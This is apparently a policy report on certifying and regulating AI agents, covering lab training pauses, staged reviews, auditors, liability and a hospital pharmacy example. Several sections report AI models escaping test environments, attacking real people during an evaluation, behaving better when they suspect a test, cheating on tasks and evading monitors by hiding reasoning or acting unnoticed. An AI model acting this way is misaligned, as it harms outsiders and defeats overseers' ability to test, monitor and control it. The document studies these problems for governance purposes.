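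In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept the largest planned run on hold. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored.

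On September 20 another research model gained limited internet access during training. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

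Reliability methods would have been useful here if applied to the shutdown instead of the model. An emergency shut-off has some chance of failing when needed, and engineers can test it in drills. As with a refund agent, 299 successful drills in realistic conditions would show 99% reliability. OpenAI's current system is meant to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so several hundred drills would be quick.

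Besides OpenAI, the companies that reported escapes from test environments that summer included Anthropic, Google and Meta (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Many researchers at these companies thought there might have been hundreds or even thousands more escapes. Calculating a failure rate from that guess would require knowing how many tests the companies ran.

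### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into three stages. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work, outside isolation | Alignment (training the model to behave as intended), filters and monitoring |
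| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment, filters and investigations afterwards |

The order reflects how much OpenAI trusts the model. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It now trains frontier models without internet access and continually uses its strongest models to attack the barriers and look for weaknesses. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

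These reviews are effectively deployment gates, and they start much earlier than the FDA's or California's, but the evidence behind them is less mature. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that is hard to foresee.

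OpenAI both writes the safety documents and judges them. An internal advisory group can check decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. The process has no outside authority like the DMV, which suspended Cruise's permits after deciding that the company had withheld facts.

US agencies have so far offered advice. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They include giving agents only the access they need, testing containment before work resumes after an incident, and notifying the government. The practices define a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits on the agents or its ability to oversee them, so an attack ordered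 by a criminal doesn't count.

The agencies also want companies to define and score near-misses. If every developer counted incidents and near-misses the same way, and also counted hours of agent activity, a regulator could eventually calculate a rate for each developer and compare them much as California compares robotaxi companies. The document sets no maximum rate, and it leaves a common severity score to future work.

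### Use inside the developer's own company

Employees usually start using a model before the public does. At OpenAI, a model at this stage can access the internet and the company's source code, internal messages and computing systems. An agent with that access could damage the systems that train its successors or the controls meant to contain them.

A use certificate could in principle cover a developer's internal use of its own model. "Writing code for the research team, with these permissions" is as clearly defined as many jobs that companies give to outside agents, and the developer can log every action. But product laws generally apply only once a product is sold or offered to the public. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market or goes into service. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses its legal duties in California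 and the EU, applies to models released outside the company. It covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might evade oversight.

OpenAI's experience suggests how such a certificate would have to work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. When a small group of employees used it under monitoring, it took unwanted actions that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that examines whole sessions and can interrupt them. It then restored limited access.

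The original tests missed the problem, so a certificate based only on them would have been worthless. Limiting the model's use and being able to suspend it worked much better. To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and reviewers judged the ones they missed to be low severity. That is encouraging, though replaying known failures is an easier test than facing new ones. Several weeks of renewed use without a serious circumvention is better evidence, but OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions that included.

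### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and the model's weights became public on November 4. By early December, it ranked first among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

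Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from its model's training data to make the model less useful to attackers. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so general progress had raised the score by much more than the removal lowered it.

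A hospital or bank that runs Kimi would still need any certificate the law requires for that use, but a criminal who downloads the same weights wouldn't seek one. The criminal can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and nobody can monitor the copy or recall it. Requiring certificates for use therefore can't restrain the people most likely to misuse the model. The last chance to act on the model itself is before its weights are published.

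For legitimate users, though, open weights solve one of the main problems with certification, because a downloaded file stays the same until its owner changes it. The owner can also run the tests for rare behaviour that require access to a model's internals. A hospital may therefore find an open model easier to certify than a hosted one, even if the same release makes cyberattacks more likely.

### A consistent system with the wrong aims

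An agent could do its job perfectly in thousands of trials because it has learned that good behaviour leads to wider permissions, which it wants for its own purposes. Rabanser and colleagues accept that such an agent would score well on their metrics.

Developers already see milder versions of the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its risk rating for catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

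Tests can't establish that a model is reliable if the model recognises them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Anthropic examined whether such suspicions affect what the model does. It used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

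That gap makes Anthropic's better results hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5. Better training could explain the whole drop, or the newer model might be better at spotting tests. Anthropic says the model more often suspects that it is being tested, which makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

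A small outside experiment suggests that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on whether it recognises that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model, a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers one artificial task.

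An agent that behaves better when it suspects a test could be certified as more reliable than it is. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of real cases but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96% of trials. It then fails on only 0.04% of trials. Demonstrating 99% reliability requires 299 trials without a failure. An agent that failed on 1% of trials would have a 5% chance of passing, but this one has an 89% chance. The example is extreme, because a model may suspect a test without acting any differently. But if it does act differently, running more trials of the same kind wouldn't reveal the bias.

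Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during a hacking evaluation by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models and advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it thinks nothing is real.

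The best way to avoid the problems of artificial tests is to test agents on real work. An agent that prepares payments for real invoices while clerks still make the payments has less reason to suspect that it is being tested. But a trial can only show how an agent behaves with the opportunities it gets. An agent that would misbehave only if it gained control of something valuable could process invoices for years without a fault.

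Monitoring after release is supposed to catch what the trials miss, but it is getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let one AI system monitor another are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing down any working, including ones that take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't check steps that the model doesn't write.

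In another experiment, AISI asked models to escape from a simulated isolated environment while a monitor watched only their actions. AISI tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In the weakest environment, it escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend toward more undetected escapes will reverse by itself.

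Limits on an agent's permissions are more dependable because they hold whatever its motives. But as agents get better at hacking, people or systems at least as skilled as the agent need to test whether it can tamper with the software that enforces those limits.

### Regulating uses or models

These cases bear on an older disagreement about whether to regulate AI models or their uses. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made an early case for regulating uses in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, whose maker can't guarantee that nobody will use it for harm. He argues that the only sure way to prevent misuse of a model is to deny people full access to it. That would leave a very powerful technology with a few companies and governments, which Howard considers a serious danger in itself. He would regulate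 applications and let many people study the models, partly because they might find defences. IEEE Spectrum published another argument for regulating use in February 2026.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers, make a related argument about misuse in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They point out that whether a persuasive email is harmful depends on whether it goes to customers or to victims of fraud, and the model asked to write it doesn't have that information. Email filters and web browsers are better placed to stop the fraud, whoever or whatever wrote the message.

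Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) extends this to catastrophic risks. They favour resilience, or strengthening society's defences so that no single failure is disastrous. Controls on who can have a model are fragile by comparison, because one leak or one uncooperative developer can defeat them. For example, American companies restrict access to their most capable hacking models, but anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that scores 81% on a hacking test.

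*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, makes the main case for regulating the model itself. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so a regulator can't rely on a list of intended uses. Developers struggle to stop a released model from causing harm, since users keep finding ways round its safeguards. And capabilities spread quickly once somebody publishes, steals or reproduces a model. The paper proposes safety standards, reporting duties that let regulators see what developers are building, and enforcement that might include licences. The standards would have developers assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, and respond to what emerges after release.

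The incidents of 2026 support the view of Anderljung and colleagues that regulation should start before deployment. At OpenAI and AISI, agents attacked outsiders during tests. Howard's rules would not have covered these attacks because they apply to applications, and none existed yet. The remedies look more like those Narayanan and Kapoor propose. OpenAI mainly added isolation, monitoring and faster shutdowns, which are ordinary security measures. A government could require developers to adopt all of them without deciding which models the public may have.

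Much of the remaining disagreement depends on how quickly defenders can respond. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days, and defenders can use the same models as attackers to find it. Preparing a country for a new pathogen takes years. OpenAI thinks AI currently gives cyber defenders a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". If so, a few months of restricted access could let defenders fix the worst flaws before everyone has the model, and resilience would depend partly on gating the model.

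Howard's worry about concentrated power still applies to this gate, because somebody has to choose who gets early access. The White House's role in the launch of GPT-5.6 shows how opaque that choice can be. Restrictions also work only where a government can enforce them. A US licensing requirement would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi's weights in China, so American hospitals and power companies would have needed defences against the model anyway.

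## How thresholds and use certificates could be combined

A government concerned about both dangerous misuse and reliability in a particular job could use compute thresholds for the first and rely on use certificates for the second. A trial in a hospital pharmacy can test whether a model catches overdoses, which a compute threshold can't show, but the trial can't show whether the same model would help someone make a nerve agent. No country has combined the two tools into one system, though most of the parts exist.

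| Layer | What it decides | Who supplies the evidence | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger based on training compute or the developer's spending | Who must be examined | The developer, with cloud companies' records as a check | Nobody, because it only starts the examination |
| Capability tests | Safeguards against misuse, and who gets access | The developer and outside evaluators | The developer and, in the EU, the European Commission |
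| Use certificate | The job, the setting and how much the system may do alone | The company selling the product and its customer | The regulator for that field |
| Monitoring in use | Whether the certificate stays valid | The customer's staff | The customer or the regulator |

A small model trained for one job may never cross the compute threshold, in which case it would need only a use certificate. Larger models need capability tests during training as well as before release, because models at several companies have already escaped from test environments.

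### From training to the night shift

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Planning a run of that size is enough to trigger the requirements, so the developer has to notify the regulator, isolate the run and test the model during training. Only the developer can halt training unless the law gives a regulator that power.

The tests show that the model knows enough toxicology to help a poisoner. The developer adds filters that block questions about lethal doses, and outside evaluators try to get round them. If the evaluators succeed, the developer should hold the model back. The European Commission could also intervene. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market. No US statute creates a general power to block a release.

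A software company then builds an agent on the model to check medicine orders. Pharmacists normally check each doctor's order for wrong doses, allergies and dangerous combinations before a nurse gives the drug. The company wants its agent to do this alone from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m.

A filter that blocks questions about lethal doses may also stop the agent from recognising a dangerous dose of morphine. The hospital therefore has to test the agent with the filters switched on, and again if the developer changes them. The developer could instead offer verified hospitals a version with fewer restrictions, which would need its own trial.

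Say the hospital gets 300 orders a night, and three of them contain a mistake that a pharmacist should stop. An agent that approved everything would be right 99% of the time, so the certificate should limit the share of mistakes the agent misses. To show at 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100, it has to catch 299 mistakes in a row, which takes about 100 nights. During the trial the agent shadows a pharmacist, who makes every decision. Other pharmacists review the orders on which the two disagreed and a sample of those on which they agreed, since both may have missed the same mistake.

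If the agent passes, it can start by approving orders that a remote pharmacist confirms, then move on to approving orders for a list of lower-risk drugs unattended. Orders for insulin, opioids and chemotherapy still go to the pharmacist on call. The drug cabinet's software blocks any dose above a fixed limit, even if the agent has approved it.

The FDA would probably treat this agent as a medical device, because no professional reviews its decision before it takes effect. The state's pharmacy board would also have to let software do a pharmacist's check. Either regulator could refuse permission or withdraw it later. The pharmacist on call can switch the agent off immediately, but only if the hospital has kept enough staff to take over.

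Suppose the developer discovers six months later that the model deceives its monitors during research work. The pharmacy trial would not have revealed this. Developers should therefore have to notify everyone who holds a certificate based on an affected model, much as a carmaker contacts owners about a recall.

### Who does the auditing

On December 3, the six companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord agreed on dates for carrying it out. By December 31, each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The planned controls deal mainly with how models behave inside the companies.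 According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

State laws go further, but more slowly.

| Law | What it requires | When |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers pay for a yearly independent audit | From January 1, 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The state sets up a system for designating private verifiers | By January 1, 2028 |
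| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling or conducting a covered AI audit must register with the state | From January 1, 2029 |

The Illinois auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how well its internal controls work. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the audit requirement takes effect. But the auditor doesn't have to test a model, and a developer that sets lenient capability thresholds and follows them could get a clean report. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares such auditors to accounting firms, and an accountant can likewise confirm that a company's books are accurate without judging whether its products work.

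California's verifiers could come closer to certification. California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026) defines them as organisations with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. It requires the state to convene working groups to identify standards, but does not set any itself. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the scheme as voluntary. An analysis by California Assembly staff describes an earlier version in which a state commission would have written both minimum standards and stricter "advanced" ones. Without a common minimum, verifiers might compete for customers by being lenient.

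A hospital could not use any of these schemes to find out whether its agent catches overdoses. Assessing that requires people who know pharmacy, and one firm is unlikely to be good at both that and auditing a developer's containment, which requires computer security expertise.

### Keeping auditors independent

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) expects governments to struggle to hire enough experts, which makes private testers attractive. He warns against copying credit-rating agencies, which gave top grades to shaky mortgage securities while being paid by the banks behind them. He prefers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which has long used independent standards to test how products fail.

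Illinois bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would also rule out other significant business between them. It calls for each company to admit several evaluators, who can say where they disagree.

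Employment ties between auditors and the companies they audit are harder to police. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises a separate standard from the same forum for overlooking recent employment and pending job offers. An early version of California's AB 1405 would have barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. According to the summary in California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026), the final law forbids auditors to seek or accept such a job during the audit and has a general rule against conflicts of interest. An auditor could therefore apply for a job at a company within days of finishing a favourable report on it.

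An evaluator may also go easy on a company in order to be invited back. Anthropic has given METR's researchers access similar to an employee's, and Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the company's approach will produce meaningful oversight. Illinois reduces this pressure by requiring developers to give auditors the materials they reasonably need, but the developer still chooses its auditor.

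Taking away a company's choice of auditor can work. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. They assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions. A regulator could copy all three changes for AI, although a developer's safeguards are much harder to measure than smokestack emissions.

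The auditors also need supervision. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors under the White House accord. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it could gain from stricter rules. California's registry will let the public report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from it.

### Whether regulators have the staff

The EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 people in July 2026, as Stan reported days before its new powers began. If the number of models above 10²⁶ operations grows as projected, a staff of 36 would be roughly one person per model in 2027 and one for every six models in 2030. The EU's own threshold is lower, so it covers even more models.

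A central unit of 36 people couldn't also issue use certificates. If each review took three people two months, the unit could complete 72 a year, while the US alone has about 6,000 hospitals. Regulators for medicine, banking and transport would have to handle certificates in their own fields. The central unit could develop shared test methods and tell these regulators about flaws in particular models.

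Illinois will charge large developers a proportional share of the cost of running its law. The money could pay for more staff, but it won't make scarce experts easier to recruit. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, favours letting companies design their safety practices while government checks their claims. It concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluators to make this work.

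### Who answers for a failure

Lorica asks how to tell a fault in a model from a mistake by the company using it. A certificate helps by recording in advance who controls what.

| What went wrong in the pharmacy | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The developer replaced the model without notice | The developer |
| The agent's connection to the patient records dropped allergies | The software company |
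| The hospital used the agent on the children's ward, which the certificate excluded | The hospital |
| The agent missed a mistake, within its certified error rate | No one in particular |

The hospital's logs have to show which version ran and what information it received, or nobody will be able to tell these cases apart.

In the last case, an agent that just meets its limit would miss about 11 mistakes a year, and some could injure patients even though everyone had followed the rules. A patient shouldn't have to prove negligence to be compensated, so the hospital or the software company could carry insurance for such injuries. Insurers lack past data, but they could make a first estimate of the risk from the certified error rate and the known number of orders.

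Existing law divides responsibility less neatly. The Princeton University researchers read the Air Canada ruling as making organisations responsible for what their agents tell people, but the ruling came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind courts. The EU's revised product liability directive counts software as a product, so an injured person can claim from the maker of a defective system without proving negligence. In Illinois, nobody can sue a developer simply for breaking SB 315, but people keep their rights under other laws.

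An early version of California's SB 813 would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, leaving an injured person to prove otherwise. This presumption doesn't appear in the summary of the final law. It would give companies a reason to join a voluntary scheme, but it would also protect a developer that learned of a flaw after certification and did nothing. If lawmakers revive it, they should limit it to companies that complied with the certificate's terms and promptly reported problems.

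### Learning from near-misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew on the same approach had nearly crashed the same way. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

The US set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names and circulates warnings. NASA can't punish anyone. The FAA can, but it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes are excluded. The Princeton researchers credit the system with enormous safety gains, though aviation improved in many other ways over the same decades.

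They want a similar system for AI agents, in which each report would identify the kind of failure, such as inconsistency or misplaced confidence. Suppose a nurse notices that the pharmacy agent approved a thousandfold overdose because it misread "mcg" (micrograms) as milligrams. She stops the dose, so there is no injury to report. If she reports the error confidentially anyway, every hospital using the same version could check for it that day. One report can be worth more with AI agents than in aviation, because every copy of the software is likely to share the flaw.

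The Illinois law wouldn't normally require a report in this case. Its mandatory reports cover events such as catastrophic harm, or a loss of control that causes injury. The state will keep those reports confidential and publish anonymised totals every year from 2029.

Confidential reports can't replace mandatory ones, since a hospital shouldn't be able to hide a patient's death from the regulator. They also can't provide a failure rate, because a rise in reports might mean that the agent has got worse or that nurses have become more willing to report.

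### Cost and the advantage to large firms

Certification has fixed costs that are hardest for small organisations to bear. If a local trial cost $200,000, a hospital with 300 orders a night would pay about $1.80 per order over the first year, while one with ten a night would pay about $55. The small hospital would also need eight years to collect 299 mistakes. The software company could instead pool trials from many hospitals that use the same configuration. Each new hospital would then run only a short check on its own patients and equipment.

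Pooling helps small hospitals more than small software companies, because established vendors already have customers who can run trials. A regulator could narrow the gap between small and established vendors by giving every applicant access to a shared set of secret test cases. It could also require certificates only for work where mistakes are serious and hard to undo, so an agent that drafts letters for a clerk shouldn't need one.

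The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends starting with mandatory transparency, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good reason not to write a particular test into law. A limit on missed overdoses should stay useful longer, since it doesn't depend on how the software works. The testing methods will still need revision, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that they are already falling behind the systems.

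### Gaming the certificate

A company could seek approval for an easy job, such as checking repeat orders of paracetamol for healthy adults, then market the product as "certified for pharmacy use". A narrow certificate is acceptable if software stops the agent from handling anything else. The label should also state what share of the hospital's orders the certificate covers.

An agent can also keep its error rate low by referring every hard case to a person. If it referred 40% of the 300 orders, the pharmacist on call would get a referral every five minutes all night. The certificate therefore needs to limit referrals as well as missed mistakes.

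Training to the test is harder when the test consists of the hospital's own new orders, because the developer can't see them in advance. But rare emergencies may not come up in 100 nights, so assessors have to add invented cases. Developers may learn to recognise these if assessors reuse them. Audits after release provide a check on the trial's results. If an agent that missed nothing in its trial misses 5% of mistakes in use, the regulator should suspend the certificate and find out why the trial was misleading.

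### Delaying a system that is safer than people

Tired pharmacists also miss mistakes. Suppose they miss 3% of them at night and the agent would miss only 0.5%. The agent is better, yet it has a 22% chance of catching 299 mistakes in a row.

If the hospital only had to show that the agent misses fewer than 3% of mistakes, the agent would need to catch 99 in a row. That would take 33 nights instead of 100 and raise the agent's chance of passing to 61%. Waiting the extra 67 nights lets through about five mistakes per hospital that the agent would have caught, or about 5,000 across 1,000 hospitals. Waiting compares even less favourably at a small hospital with no pharmacist on duty at night.

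This is a strong argument for measuring human performance first and setting the initial limit near it. The hospital still needs the trial to find out whether the agent is better. A regulator might also reasonably require the agent to outperform pharmacists, not just match them, before thousands of hospitals adopt the same model, because a shared model could start making the same mistake in all of them at once, which pharmacists in different hospitals don't do.

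Patients can benefit from the agent's checks during the trial. The pharmacist can decide on each order first, then see whether the agent disagreed, with time to reconsider before the drug leaves the pharmacy. The first decision is still a fair measure of the pharmacist's own performance.
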